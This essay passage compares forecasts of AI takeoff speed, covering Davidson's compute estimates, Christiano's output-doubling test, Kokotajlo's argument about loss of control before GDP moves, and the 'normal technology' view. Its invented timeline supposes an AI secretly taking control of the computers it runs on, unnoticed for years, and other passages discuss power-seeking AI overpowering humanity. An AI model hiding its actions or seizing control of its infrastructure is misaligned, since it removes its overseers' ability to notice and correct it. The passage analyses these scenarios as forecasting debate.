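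The first measure starts when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is 20 per cent of what workers earn if they receive about half of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue run rate of $131 billion is a little over 1 per cent of this. The comparison is loose, since customers gain more than they pay and AI may be able to do much that nobody yet uses it for.

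To estimate the time, Davidson uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that run on it. He guesses that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 per cent of them. His summary for Open Philanthropy (2023) gives three estimates.

| Method | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
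| Human investment alone, in a simple calculation | 8 |
| Full model, including AI that speeds up research | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

His own estimate was also 3 years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years. The simulations ignore delays in deploying AI, so they are much more informative about its abilities than about its effects.

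He also compared successive doublings of world output. Christiano's test amounts to checking whether one doubling takes at least four times as long as the next. Davidson calculated that this ratio has stayed below 3 since 1100 and below 2 since 1913. This is decent evidence for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, though it comes from a world in which people did all the research. Davidson still guessed that a couple of future ratios would reach 3 or 4.

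Impact can also grow faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until an AGI with its own goals overpowers humanity. This is roughly Yudkowsky's forecast, and it doesn't require a jump in capability.

### Losing control before GDP moves

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He thinks what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and loss of control would both result from AI's abilities, but after different delays. An invention may take years to spread through the economy, whereas a power-seeking AI only has to neutralise its opponents.

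Kokotajlo's precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output began to grow much faster only around 1850. Commenters disputed how unusual growth already was in 1700. One figure in that exchange was 0.14 per cent a year, at which output doubles in about 500 years. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 as the time when growth first began to look abnormal, and that the point of no return had already passed.

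The example shows that power can shift long before world output does. It is a weaker guide to timing, because the conquests took two centuries and the Europeans' victims could see them coming. Kokotajlo warns against relying on it, since nothing in it corresponds to an AI that escapes its makers' control. Christiano was not persuaded when he and Kokotajlo discussed the argument. He expects AI products to be developed quickly enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions arrive.

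### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate abilities from effects, but they come to almost the opposite conclusion from Kokotajlo's. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides progress into the invention of new methods, the development of applications and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve very quickly, but applications don't matter until people and organisations change how they work, and they change slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity.

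American firms' slow adoption of AI fits this view better than Anthropic's revenue does. The strongest reply is that these delays hold back only technology that people have to adopt. Software that could copy itself, earn money or break into computers would not depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is different from power. An AI gets power largely because people give it access and authority, which they can limit, and defenders can use AI too. Their answer is reasonable for the systems firms now buy, but it depends on companies keeping those limits when rivals that drop them move faster.

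### One history, two verdicts

People can disagree about AI takeoff only because they define it differently. For example, in an invented timeline, AI matches human experts in March of year 3 and far surpasses them five days later. That December it secretly takes control of the computers it runs on, and nobody notices until year 12.

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | Growth in world output |
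|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 100% | 9% |
| 6 | 100% | 14% |
| 7 | 100% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 24% |
| 9 | 100% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 45% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition because output more than doubles over the four years from year 6 to year 9, before it first doubles within a single year, in year 11. Bostrom's definition measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is five days here, so by his definition the takeoff is fast. AI Impacts gives his categories as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.

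Davidson and Kokotajlo agree about every event. Davidson's measures give two years for capability and three for impact. Kokotajlo would point out that people lost control while growth was still 3 per cent, so the eight years of rising growth that followed came too late to warn anyone.

### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies which quantity it means. A takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" can also be one that Bostrom calls "moderate". Davidson's estimate of three years and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades could both be right, because Davidson leaves out the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor write about.

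Christiano and Yudkowsky make different predictions about the same quantity, economic growth. Christiano expects years of extraordinary growth before the most powerful AI systems arrive, and Yudkowsky does not. They differ because they disagree about whether an AI slightly below human generality is nearly as useful as one slightly above it. Kokotajlo and proponents of the normal technology view instead disagree about whether an AI can gain power over people without first spreading through their economy.

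In 2025, several participants in the debate published work along these lines. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, places the decisive choice about control in the autumn of 2027, before the boom in robot factories. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely depends on how takeoff unfolds. They compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, where nobody can predict how each molecule will move but everyone knows the ice will melt. Years of smooth progress would therefore not be evidence against their conclusion.

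Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much the feedback loop could speed up progress. If AI fully automated research on AI software, they thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

That November, Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how soon it could be built.
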